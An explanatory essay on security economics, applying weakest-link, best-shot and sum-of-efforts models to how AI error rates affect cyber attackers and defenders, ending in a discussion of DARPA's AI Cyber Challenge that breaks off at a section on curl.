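# Weakest-link and best-shot security: when AI errors help attackers and when they help defenders

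## Three ways that efforts add up to security

Security economics studies how costs and incentives, alongside technical design, determine whether a system stays safe. The field took shape shortly after 2000. As Ross Anderson recounts in the textbook chapter *Economics* (2020), researchers had noticed that many security failures could be explained by incentives, because the people guarding a system were often not the people who suffered when it failed. One of the field's basic tools sorts systems by how the efforts of many people combine. In a weakest-link system the lowest effort determines the outcome, in a best-shot system the highest effort does, and in a sum-of-efforts system everyone's effort counts together. This distinction has become relevant to artificial intelligence because attackers and defenders now both rely on AI models that sometimes fail, and a failed attempt can be ruinous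 under one structure but do almost no harm under another.

### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance describes which side a situation favors by comparing how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. The term comes from military studies. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, cite an example from Sean Lynn-Jones, who wrote on the theory in the 1990s. If a state must invest $3 million to successfully attack a state that has invested $1 million in its defense, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it similarly, comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Writers on computer security have since borrowed the idea. *Uplifted Attackers,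 Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that lag behind in cyber defense, uses the term for the comparative investment each side needs to win.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find two hidden assumptions in the 3:1 formula. The first is that the ratio holds at every level of spending, so that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. There is no general reason why it should. For example, half a border wall does little because attackers can walk around it, while a whole wall costs twice as much but is worth far more than twice as much. The second is that success is all or nothing, which suits conquest better than an attempt to disrupt a power grid. Their own measure therefore gives the least an attacker must spend to reach a chosen level of expected success for each amount the defender might spend, so the balance becomes a curve rather than a single number.

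However, a cheap attack is not much of an advantage if the attacker gains nothing from it. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Slayton argues from a cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran, that any measurement of the balance has to include what an operation is worth to both sides, as well as what it costs.

### An island and a missile

The half-built wall is a weakest-link defense. The classic account of such defenses is the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 paper on public goods, which everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to pay. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where no common authority runs the flood defenses and each family builds the dike along its own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike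 and floods everybody, so whoever built that dike determines how safe the island is. A city under missile attack is the opposite case, because one accurate defensive shot saves it even if all the others miss.

The temptation to free-ride, or enjoy the good while leaving the work to others, is much weaker under the weakest-link rule than under best shot. A family on Anarchia that skimps on its dike floods its own house, though it also has no reason to build higher than the lowest of its neighbors' dikes. In the city, each battery's owner can hope that somebody else will pay for the good one. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players who moved in turn. Their results strongly confirmed the prediction that free-riding would be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under best shot.

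Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* (2000), found a gap in the island story. An islander can build a dike around all of his own land, including the inland boundary, and then he no longer depends on anyone. On a square island split between two owners, this takes three sides' worth of dike instead of two. The neighbor can use the inland stretch for free, so between them they build five sides where a joint project would have needed four. Similarly, a company that can cut its own servers off from a shared network has largely escaped the risk from its most careless partner. "Weakest link" therefore describes a system only as long as its members cannot isolate themselves at an affordable price.

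### Who works and who free-rides

Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), turned Hirshleifer's categories into a model of computer systems. Each agent *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ*, which costs *cᵢ* per unit, and receives a value *vᵢ* if the system works. The system works with probability *P(F)*, where *P* rises with *F* but by less and less. *F* is the minimum of the efforts under weakest link, their maximum under best shot, and their total under sum of efforts, which Varian calls "total effort". Agent *i* therefore expects to gain

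*P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ*

and keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in.

Suppose a hospital and a small clinic share a records system that works with probability *P(F) = F/(1 + F)*, so it works half of the time when *F* is 1 and 75% of the time when *F* is 3. The hospital values a working system at 16 and the clinic at 4, and a unit of effort costs either of them 1. An agent working alone would stop where *(1 + F)² = v/c*, which is an effort of 3 for the hospital and 1 for the clinic. The table gives the outcome when each chooses for itself, and its last column gives the reliability that would be best for the two together.

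| Structure | Hospital's effort | Clinic's effort | System works | Best for both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 3 | 0 | 75% | 78% |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 50% | 68% |
| Best shot | 3 | 0 | 75% | 78% |

Under sum of efforts, the clinic makes no effort. Because the hospital's effort is already at 3, a little effort from the clinic would bring it a benefit of only 0.25 per unit, at a cost of 1 per unit. Varian shows that, in general, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and sets the system's reliability.

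Under weakest link, the clinic sets the level of security. The hospital would be willing to make an effort of 3, but anything above the clinic's 1 would be wasted. An effort of 1 each is also only the best of many stable outcomes. If both made an effort of 0.5, or of zero, neither could improve matters by working harder alone, so those outcomes are stable too. Economists call an outcome where no one gains by changing course alone a Nash equilibrium. Varian expects agents to settle on the highest of these equilibria, since both prefer it. If one agent moves first and the other can see its effort, the highest is the only equilibrium.

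Best shot gives the same figures here as sum of efforts, but the two cases are not always equivalent, although Varian treats them as if they were. Suppose the clinic valued the system at 9. Alone it would make an effort of 2, for a reliability of 67%. Under sum of efforts the hospital would then add a third unit, spending 1 for an improvement worth about 1.33 to it. Under best shot the hospital cannot add to the clinic's work. It would have to make the whole effort of 3 itself for the same 1.33, so it would do nothing. The clinic can therefore end up making all the effort even though it values the system less. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) proves something similar for groups in conflict. Under best shot, the members who care most may free-ride on one who cares less, provided the gap between them is not too large.

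In every row of the table, the agents do less than would be best for them jointly. Varian shows that under sum of efforts, making the agent with the lowest costs pay for the others' losses corrects this. Both agents in the example have the same costs, so the hospital can be that agent. If it owed 4 whenever the system failed, it would act as though the system were worth 20 to it, which is what the system is worth to the two agents together. Under weakest link, this kind of strict liability generally fails. A court has to set a standard of care instead and charge whoever falls below it.

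### What happens as more agents join

Varian's best-known result is about numbers. As agents join, a sum-of-efforts system becomes more reliable and a weakest-link system less so.

The reason is that agents differ in their costs. Suppose every agent values the system at 16, and a coin toss decides whether each agent's unit cost is 1 or 4. Acting alone, a low-cost agent would bring the system to 75% reliability, and a high-cost agent would stop at 50%. Under sum of efforts, the lowest-cost agent sets the level, so the group needs only one low-cost member to reach 75%. Under weakest link, the highest-cost agent sets it, so a single high-cost member keeps the system at 50%. With two agents, average reliability is about 69% under sum of efforts and 56% under weakest link. With ten agents, the averages are almost exactly 75% and 50%, because a group that large almost certainly includes both a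 low-cost member and a high-cost one.

Varian also shows that adding agents changes nothing in either structure if all the agents are identical. Differences among agents cause the damage in a weakest-link system, and adding agents only makes such differences more likely.

The effect of group size depends on whether "sum" means total or average effort. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) divides the total effort by the number of agents, which reverses the effect of growth. Each agent then gets only a share of the benefit of its own work, and that share shrinks as the group grows. Everyone protects the system in equilibrium only if the expected loss exceeds the cost of protection multiplied by the number of agents. Varian's version, which uses the total, fits a fixed job that many people can share, such as testing one program,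 while the averaged version fits a network in which each newcomer adds another machine to protect.

Grossklags and colleagues are also more pessimistic than Varian about large weakest-link systems. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of making no effort, there is a 63% chance that at least one makes none. In their model, an agent can insure itself, for instance by keeping backups, which limits the damage from an attack without preventing it. Sensible agents anticipate that someone will probably undermine the common protection, so they stop paying for it and spend the money on backups instead.

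### When attackers pick the weakest target

In all of these cases the agents share the same outcome, but in many others an attack harms only some of them. For example, a spammer who wants a few thousand computers to send from does not care whose they are, and takes the ones with the poorest protection. Grossklags and colleagues call this the weakest-target game. As in a weakest-link system, the attack succeeds where effort is lowest, but here it harms only the agents at that lowest level.

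That small change removes any resting point. Whoever is at the bottom can escape by doing slightly more than the next agent. Nobody wants to do *much* more than the next agent, since the excess buys nothing. So each agent has a reason to move whatever the others do, and the only equilibrium is one in which agents pick their levels of protection at random, with some chance of giving up on protection and insuring instead. When insurance costs *c* and the expected loss from an attack is *pL*, that chance is

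*1 − (c/pL)^(1/(N−1))*

for *N* agents. If insurance costs half the expected loss, it is 50% with two agents and about 7% with eleven. In a crowd, agents gamble that somebody else will be the easiest prey.

This version assumes an attacker who always beats the weakest agent, however strong that agent is. If everyone spends more on protection, the attack still succeeds, because someone is still the weakest. Grossklags and colleagues also study a milder case in which protection can stop the attack even on the weakest agent, as when an easily installed fix exists for the one flaw the attacker knows. If protection costs no more than insurance, full protection by everyone is then the only stable outcome that does not involve chance. Whether spending more on protection is worthwhile therefore depends on whether good protection defeats attacks or only diverts them.

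### Programmers, testers and architects

Real systems tend to mix the structures, and software is the standard example. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), observe that a program's correctness can depend on its weakest link, the most careless programmer, who introduces the flaw that lets an attacker in. Testing a program for flaws may depend on the testers' combined effort, since each additional hour of searching can turn up something new. And security sometimes depends on one outstanding person whom several mediocre ones could not replace, such as the architect who designs the system so that a whole class of mistakes cannot do harm.

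Anderson and Moore conclude from Varian's result about numbers that software companies should employ more testers and fewer but more competent programmers. Anderson's chapter adds that by the early 2000s Microsoft had more test engineers than software engineers. That fits the advice, but it is only one company, and there are other reasons to hire testers. The advice also depends on how much programmers differ in care, because in Varian's model the number of programmers would not matter if they were all equally careful.

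A system can also fall between the categories or move from one to another. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original paper, describes intermediate cases by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Equal weights produce a sum of efforts, putting all the weight on the smallest produces a weakest link, and weights between these extremes produce intermediate cases. Grossklags and colleagues give an example in which the defenders' problem changes from weakest-link to best-shot. Two computers exchange messages, and an attacker first targets whichever is less secure. Once both are well protected, the attacker turns to the routes between them and has to block them all, since one open route keeps the computers connected.

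### Attackers have a structure too

Much writing on security treats defense as a weakest-link problem and attack as a best-shot problem, because the defender has to find every flaw while the attacker can use any that the defender has missed. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, model a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs only one. With enough fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if defense has the advantage on each front, and the defender sometimes does best to surrender without a fight. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) calculates that the defender fares as if the attacker's budget were multiplied by the number of weak points. With 20 weak points, a defender who outspends the attacker ten to one is still more likely than not to be breached. The calculation treats every weak point as equally exposed, so it overstates the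 risk to a defender who has put the valuables behind several layers.

But which side has which role depends on the conflict, and the roles can reverse. Chowdhury and Topolyan point out that when intelligence agencies hunt a terrorist organization, the agencies face a best-shot problem, because one agency uncovering one plot may expose the whole network. The terrorists face a weakest-link problem, because they are only as safe as their most careless member. When the same organization mounts an attack, the roles reverse, and the agencies lose if a single attempt gets through. If the agencies divide the territory so that each covers a different part, their security depends on the sum of their efforts instead.

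A single burglary can involve all of this. The house has two doors and nine windows, and the burglar needs only one that opens. Ten good locks do not make up for a bad eleventh, so the household has a weakest-link problem and the burglar a best-shot one. Once he is inside, these roles reverse. He has to find the jewelry, leave unseen and sell it to someone who will not talk, and a mistake at any step ruins the job, while the household needs only one barking dog, wakeful neighbor or working camera. If the jewelry is in a safe, the minutes of drilling add up no matter who holds the drill, so a second burglar helps. The hours add up in the same way when neighbors take turns watching the street. The burglar probably chose this house because it was the only one on the street without an alarm. If the owner had installed one, he might well have gone next door.

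## How error rates change the odds for each side

Hirshleifer and Varian wrote about many agents who each decide how much effort to make. Applying their categories to the tries and steps of a single AI system extends the original theory, because a model doesn't choose its effort and simply succeeds or fails at each attempt. The extension works because the highest or lowest value still determines the outcome. If each attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, a task that needs only one success in many tries depends on the highest score and is a best shot, while a task that needs every step to work depends on the lowest score and is a weakest link. Free-riding does not carry over, since a model doesn't put less effort into one try because another will follow.

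### Many tries and many steps

Let *p* be the per-attempt success rate, the probability that one try achieves the goal. If the tries are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, all *k* of them fail with probability *(1 − p)^k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

AI researchers call this at-least-one rate pass@k. At a success rate of 5%, fifty tries bring it to 92%.

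A chain is a task made of steps that must all succeed. If each of *m* steps works with probability *p*, the whole chain works with probability

*p^m*

A model that gets 95% of its steps right completes a 32-step chain only 19% of the time. A model that is nearly always wrong does far better than that if it has fifty tries at one task and needs only one to succeed. The formula for the chain also gives the every-time rate, or pass^k, the probability that *k* tries at a task all succeed. An AI that handles 99% of security alerts correctly has only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred of them without a mistake.

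Errors matter less in sum-of-efforts tasks. If a model searches for flaws in a program and every flaw it finds is useful, fifty tries with a 5% chance of success each yield 2.5 flaws on average. A failed try adds nothing to that total, but it doesn't reduce what the other tries contribute.

Better models therefore help most when every step in a chain must succeed. Raising the success rate of each try from 5% to 10% increases the chance of at least one success in fifty tries from 92% to just over 99%, a small gain because the chance was already high. Raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% increases the chance of completing a 32-step chain from 19% to 72%.

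Retries help a chain even more. If the model can repeat each failed step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The chain then succeeds 92% of the time. This assumes that retrying carries no penalty, that the second try is independent of the first, and that the model detects the first failure. In security, any of these conditions can fail to hold.

### When a failed try gives the attacker away

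A burglar who rattles the wrong window may wake the household. Suppose each round of an attack brings success with probability *p*, brings exposure that ends the attack with probability *d*, and otherwise changes nothing, so that the attacker can go again. The attacker wins at once with probability *p*, and with probability *1 − p − d* is back at the start. If *s* is the chance of eventual success, then *s = p + (1 − p − d)s*, which gives

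*s = p/(p + d)*

If each try has a 5% chance of success and a 5% chance of exposure, the attacker has at most a 50% chance of succeeding before being exposed, even with unlimited tries. Without the risk of exposure, fifty tries gave a 92% chance. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so halving the model's chance of exposure helps the attacker exactly as much as doubling its chance of success. If an intrusion has five consecutive stages with these odds, the attacker gets through all of them about 3% of the time.

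This assumes that an exposed attacker cannot try again. If the attacker can return with new accounts and servers, exposure ends only one campaign, and with even odds in each campaign, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 97%. Lohn (2025) makes the same qualification in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a survey of forty-four possible effects of AI. A failed campaign does the attacker little harm unless it reveals techniques or equipment needed for the next one.

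### Errors that come together

A model that fails against a target once may well fail again for the same reason. Such failures are called correlated errors, and they make repeated tries less useful. Suppose a model breaks into half of its targets 10% of the time and can never break into the rest, so its average success rate is 5%. Fifty tries per target then succeed against about 50% of the targets. If every try had an independent 5% chance of success, they would succeed against about 92%.

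Older automated attacks are an extreme case of attempts that fail together. Worms and networks of hijacked computers can attack in enormous numbers, but *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) points out that defenses that stop one copy typically stop them all. AI agents that varied their approach would make more independent attempts, so they would be more dangerous at the same success rate per attempt.

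Correlated errors can help in a chain. If a model either does all 32 steps correctly or gets them all wrong, 95% reliability per step gives it a 95% chance of completing the chain. But correlation also makes retries less useful. If the model can never do half of the steps it fails, a free retry of each step raises its chance of completing the chain from 19% to only 44%.

The odds also depend on how much the attacker's and defender's discoveries overlap. Lohn's survey describes a superior defensive AI that finds and blocks a million ways into a system, and an inferior offensive AI that finds a thousand. If both draw at random from the same pool, the attacker may still win. Even if the million made up 99.9% of the pool, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the attacker's thousand was not blocked. But if the better AI finds everything the worse one does, every way in that the attacker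 finds is already blocked. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise find that correlation between the two sides' discoveries favors the defender.

Relying on the same few AI systems can also hurt defenders. If those systems write or guard most of the world's software, a single weakness could expose many organizations at once. Lohn suggests developers could reduce this risk by instructing the systems to vary their designs.

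### Telling right from wrong, and the price of a mistake

Repeated attempts only help someone who can recognize which one worked. The time or money spent checking is the verification cost. If producing and checking one output costs *c*, and each output has probability *p* of being correct, a correct output costs *c/p* on average. A model that is right 5% of the time needs an average of twenty outputs to produce a correct one. At ten cents per output, with an automatic check, that comes to $2. If an expert has to spend $100 worth of time checking each output, it comes to $2,002.

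An unreliable check can accept more wrong outputs than correct ones. Suppose a check accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 10% of the wrong ones. Since wrong outputs are nineteen times as common as correct ones, about two thirds of the outputs it accepts are wrong.

Attackers can often tell from the target's response whether an attempt worked. For example, they can test a stolen password by trying to log in. A defender who installs a fix may not learn for weeks whether it closed the hole or broke something else. But some of the attackers' outputs are also hard to check, such as a document that may be a decoy.

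Mistakes also differ in price. If a success is worth *V* and a failure does damage *L*, a try pays only when

*p·V > c + (1 − p)·L*

Suppose an attacker's model succeeds 5% of the time, each success earns $10,000, and each try costs $10. If failures do the attacker no other damage, each try earns $490 on average, but the profit disappears if each failure costs the attacker more than about $516 on top of the $10. Now suppose a defender's AI writes correct fixes 95% of the time. Each correct fix is worth $1,000, and each bad one brings down a system at a loss of $50,000. Ignoring the cost of running the AI, the defender loses $1,550 per fix on average and would need the AI to be right just over 98% of the time to break even.

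These figures are invented, but bad fixes can do real harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many industries. Lohn's survey uses the incident to illustrate why defense demands reliability.

### Layers of defense

The survey lists "attackers must penetrate all defenses" among the arguments that favor defense, and "attackers only need one success" among those that favor offense. Both are correct. A single intrusion has to get past every barrier, but a series of attempted intrusions is a best-shot problem, in which one success is enough.

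Lohn's 2026 paper puts the two together. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *q*, one attack gets through all of them with probability *q^n*, and the chance that at least one of *N* attacks gets through is

*1 − (1 − q^n)^N*

The layers can be quite unreliable. Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach at about 0.1% against five attacks. Against a million attacks, the defender needs about 25 such layers to keep the chance of a breach at 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of attacks requires roughly three more layers.

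This depends on the layers failing independently. If one attack in a thousand finds something that opens every layer, such as an administrator's password, then at least one of a thousand attacks will probably succeed, however many layers there are. Some systems also have very few layers. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014, for example, let outsiders read other people's private data from web servers that had to be open to the public.

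Attackers who learn are a greater problem. If an attacker must beat fifteen layers in a single run, and each layer fails 5% of the time, the attacker needs about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs on average. If each layer stays broken once beaten, the attacker gets through after an average of 285 failed tries.

However, those are also 285 chances to notice the attacker. With a 5% chance of detection each time, Lohn calculates that even 100,000 such attackers would have less than a 5% chance of achieving a single breach. This figure is too optimistic because it assumes every attacker fails the average number of times, when lucky attackers fail far less often. Accounting for this variation, an attacker gets past each layer unseen about 51% of the time, and past all fifteen about once in 22,000 campaigns. Out of 100,000 attackers, four or five would get in. Seven more layers would bring the chance of a breach back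 below 5%, so Lohn's broader conclusion that a modest amount of extra defense can offset a very large increase in attacks still holds.

### Does noise favor the attacker?

Many people in the security industry think that unreliable AI is more useful for attack than for defense. Bulut (2026) makes the argument clearly in *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*. An attacker can ask a model for twenty phishing emails, throw away nineteen, touch up the best one and send it. Variation between the model's answers helps the attacker find a good one with little extra effort. In early 2024, criminals used a deepfake video call to defraud the engineering firm Arup of $25 million, and their fake executive only had to be convincing for one call.

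For a defender, the same variation means false alarms, missed attacks and unsafe actions. A made-up detail in an incident report misleads investigators, and a wrong automatic response can cause an outage. After enough of these errors, staff stop trusting the tool even when it is right. Bulut adds that people forgive such mistakes less readily in machines than in colleagues. Organizations tend to stop using an AI agent that disconnects the wrong computer, whereas an analyst who makes the same mistake faces a review.

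The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reaches a similar view of the near term. AI can reduce the steps and time an attacker needs, but defenders find it harder to speed up checking alerts and installing fixes, because that work involves several teams and can itself do harm.

In this argument, the attacker has a best-shot problem where success is easy to verify and failures are harmless, while the defender has a weakest-link problem where failures do serious damage. This describes some attacks well, but it fits phishing better than it fits what happens after someone clicks the link.

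In *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, an article for the software company Splunk, Bianco examines the attack after an intruder has broken in. The intruder still has to explore the network, secure a lasting foothold and move from machine to machine without setting off an alarm. Once a technique is exposed, defenders can record it, share it and block it everywhere from then on. AI agents may be easier to catch than careful people because they can leave more traces, and Bianco expects them to fall for decoys that a human intruder would distrust.

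Yet Bianco also believes that tolerance for error favors attackers, who can succeed "even if their AI fails 95% of the time." Whether that is true depends on how likely failures are to expose the attack. With a 95% failure rate, an attacker has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty tries if failures go unnoticed, but even odds at best if each try is as likely to expose the attack as to succeed. So Bianco's two claims fit different parts of an attack. Outside the network, a failed email usually does the attacker no harm, but an error inside the network can end the attack.

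Bianco worries more about speed, because an AI intruder may finish before anyone has looked at the alarm. Lohn's layered model partly supports this concern. If attack and detection speed up by the same factor, any one intrusion is as likely to succeed as before, though more intrusions fit into a day. If only the attack speeds up, the attacker's odds improve sharply.

Wasted tries can be expensive even outside the network. Herley (2012) showed in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that attackers also have false positives, meaning targets they attack without gaining anything. Sending a million emails costs a scammer almost nothing, but as StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains, dealing with the people who reply is the largest expense, and some of them drop out before they pay. An implausible story about Nigerian riches puts off people who would have become suspicious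 later, and leaves the scammer with the most gullible.

Herley's central finding is that as potential victims become rarer, the share of them that an attacker can profitably pursue falls sharply. To see why, consider an invented example in which a scammer's opening email draws replies from 90% of the people who would eventually pay and 1% of those who would not. Each reply costs $20 to pursue, and each payer brings in $200.

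| Share who would pay | Replies for each payer found | Cost for each payer found | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.1 | $42 | $158 profit |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12.1 | $242 | $42 loss |

To make money from the second group, the scammer needs a more selective email. One that draws 30% of the payers and 0.1% of everyone else lowers the cost to $87, but the scammer loses the other 70% of payers.

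This limits noisy attacks, but AI may loosen the limit. The expense in Herley's account is mostly human time. If a model could conduct the correspondence for 20 cents per reply, the original email would be profitable in both groups, and the scammer could afford to pursue nearly everyone. Cheap AI makes false positives matter less when it does the follow-up work itself, but they still matter a lot when each one uses up something scarce, such as a secret software flaw or a place to hide.

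Bulut does not think the defenders' disadvantage is permanent either. Defenders own the sensors and controls, so they can check a model's suggestions against what is happening on the network, limit what the model may do, and reverse its mistakes. If the defender in the earlier example could undo a bad fix for $2,000 instead of losing $50,000, an AI that was right 95% of the time would bring in an average of $850 per fix.

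### When both sides get better

Most of these calculations hold one side fixed while the other improves. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider both sides investing more at once. In their model of software flaws, each side searches a program at random, and the attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed. If the program has ten flaws and each side finds *x* of them, the attacker ends up with *x(10 − x)/10* usable flaws on average. That is 1.6 when each side finds two, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 again when each finds eight, and none when both find all ten. As both sides invest more, the attacker therefore benefits at first and the defender benefits later.

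This model has no separate term for reliability. An AI that makes fewer mistakes finds more flaws for the same money, so it has the same effect as a larger budget. The model also assumes that the defender successfully fixes every flaw it finds. If one fix in ten failed, the attacker would still have one usable flaw on average after both sides had found every flaw.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use missile defense to show how much such errors can matter. If each interceptor hits its target 90% of the time and the defender fires one at every incoming missile, one missile in ten gets through. A hundred missiles against a hundred interceptors therefore do ten times as much damage as ten against ten. Growth on both sides keeps favoring offense unless the defender can deploy enough interceptors to stop every missile, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think unlikely. A defender who finds every software flaw but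 fixes them badly has a milder version of the same problem, because the number of flaws is limited.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, gives the attacker's AI a second effect. Besides making attacks stronger, it weakens the defender's AI, because attackers direct their effort at whatever defenses are in place. The chance of a breach is

*b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)(1 + E))*

where *b* is the chance before either side uses AI, *h* is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack, and *E* is the combined effect of the defender's AI. Suppose *b* is 20%. A defensive AI with an effect of 3 brings the chance of a breach down to 6%. If the attacker's AI then doubles the strength of the attack, the chance rises to 11%. If it also halves the effect of the defender's AI, the chance rises to 17%.

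An error-prone AI would have a smaller *h* or *E*, but the formula doesn't distinguish a defensive AI that misses attacks from one that raises false alarms. If a false alarm shuts down a hospital's computers, the model doesn't count the harm to the defender. The main model also omits any penalty for an attacker who gets caught. Bulut's argument depends on the harm from defensive mistakes, and Bianco's reply depends on the consequences of exposure, so the model cannot settle their dispute.

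In Bono's model, if a defender has to divide a fixed capacity for handling warnings among ten systems, the attacker's advantage starts out ten times as large as with one system. If a warning on any system fully informs the defense of all the others, the increase disappears. Even 10% sharing cuts it from tenfold to about fivefold. In an extension, Bono notes that attacks across many systems leave more clues, so a defender who can connect them may push attackers toward simpler attacks. The extension thus accounts for part of the risk of exposure that the main model omits.

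Of these works, Lohn (2025) draws the most direct policy conclusion about error, in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn observes that many defensive tasks are easy individually but must be done reliably in huge numbers. Attackers typically care less about errors and depend more on originality. Lohn therefore recommends that research funding, benchmarks and news coverage, which now mostly reward AI developers for new abilities, reward them for simple tasks done without mistakes. This assumes that developers can improve reliability somewhat separately from originality. If they can, the advice makes sense mathematically, because a small gain in reliability raises the odds of completing a long chain of tasks that must all succeed far more than it raises the odds of a best shot that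 was already likely to succeed.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, warns that defenders may become unable to afford the best AI for everything they must protect, while attackers could still afford it for the one part they choose to attack.

In the longer survey, Lohn describes the AI of early 2025 as too error-prone to work without step-by-step guidance and human review, and asks what would change if AI became "reliable and independent." Defenders could get through the large amount of routine work they now leave undone. Attackers would also benefit, because a reliable agent could operate inside an isolated network where they could not send it instructions, and a government that had held back from an attack for fear of an accident might go ahead.

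## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI

An attacker who finds a flaw in a program can start trying to use it the same day. A defender who finds the same flaw still has to confirm that it is real and report it to the program's maintainers. The maintainers have to write a fix, and everyone who runs the program has to install it. AI models make mistakes at all of these stages, but a mistake does much more harm at some stages than at others.

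### The path of a single flaw

One example is a 2026 flaw in curl, a free program and code library that other software uses to transfer data over the internet. It is listed as CVE-2026-18924 in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws. Under certain conditions, curl could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, a kind of error that attackers can sometimes use to take control of a machine.

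Searching for a single flaw is a best-shot problem, because one success is enough and failed tries use only computing time. For a defender who wants to find all of a program's flaws, the result depends on the sum of efforts. Someone then has to confirm each find, and the work this takes determines how many wrong answers the searcher can tolerate. Reports also take up the time of maintainers, who are often few. Repair is a weakest-link problem, because the fix has to remove the flaw and also leave everything else working.

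Protection becomes a weakest-link problem once a fix has to be installed. Debian's security page for the flaw, *CVE-2026-18924*, shows that this widely used version of Linux had the fix in its two development versions while Debian 12 and 13, the releases meant for everyday use, were still vulnerable. Even a careful organization will miss some machines. If each of its 200 computers has a 99% chance of getting a fix, the chance that all of them get it is only 13%, and an intruder may need only one unfixed computer.

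### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge tested how well AI could find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition for two years and held the final in August 2025. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, which lasted about 143 hours. Their systems combined language models with older tools for finding flaws.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the finalists' code and the organizers' records. The organizers took 24 real open-source programs, including curl, and planted 63 flaws, most modeled on past flaws. Systems had to search an entire program in 16 tasks and examine a change to a program in the other 32. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

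Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43, or 68%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Early news reports of the final, such as CyberScoop's, gave 77% and 61% because the organizers had first announced 70 planted flaws, a number they later corrected.

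These percentages are combined results for all seven systems, so the 86% includes every flaw that at least one of them found. After one finalist, Lacrosse, ran out of memory and crashed, its only output was more than 1,200 proofs of the same planted flaw.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the awards ceremony, gives this as the cost of each success of any kind, including a correct verdict on somebody else's report, so it isn't the cost of a repaired flaw. The slides put total spending at $359,000. If DARPA divided that total by the number of successes, there were about 2,360 of them, so the same flaws must have been counted many times. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them. Total spending was about $6,600 for each of the 54 patched flaws, planted and real. That is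 still within the range of what companies pay for a single report of a serious flaw, though it leaves out two years of engineering.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to how reliably the systems kept running. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up. The systems in second and third place stalled partway through, probably because one task needed about a terabyte of disk space. Although success at finding flaws depends on the best attempt, a single failure such as a full disk can end an unattended run of 143 hours.

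The government then paid the finalists to look for flaws in software that people use. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### Tests that throw out wrong answers

Language models produce many wrong answers, but the competition systems could discard many of these without human review. To prove a flaw existed, a system had to supply an input that made the program crash or misbehave in some other detectable way. If the input did neither, the system could drop the claim or try again.

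To test the repair, the system rebuilt the program with the proposed patch, ran the same input again and checked that the crash was gone. Six of the seven systems also ran regression tests, the project's own checks that its normal functions still work. A patch that stops the crash by disabling a useful feature would probably fail these tests. If a patch failed, the model could use the error messages to try again.

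These tests make repair a best-shot problem, because a system can write twenty patches and submit one that passes instead of having to get the first one right. Team Atlanta ran eight different patching agents and stopped as soon as any of them produced a patch that passed.

However, a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong, for example if it blocks one crashing input but a slightly different input still crashes the program. Most teams therefore tested their patches on more crashing inputs before submitting them, and the organizers scored each patch against the inputs that all the teams had found. Success also varied by programming language. CyberScoop reported that the 11 patches for real flaws were all for Java programs, and that the systems patched none of the six real flaws they found in C programs.

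The competition also put a low price on mistakes. If *r* is the share of a system's submissions on a task that were correct, the penalties that Zhang and colleagues report fit a multiplier of

*1 − (1 − r)^4*

A system that was right half the time lost only 6% of its points on that task, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Fewer than a third of the patches from one finalist, Theori, were correct, so it lost about 16 of its 227 points and fell from second place to third. Wrong answers are a much greater burden for human maintainers than these penalties suggest.

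### What happened at curl

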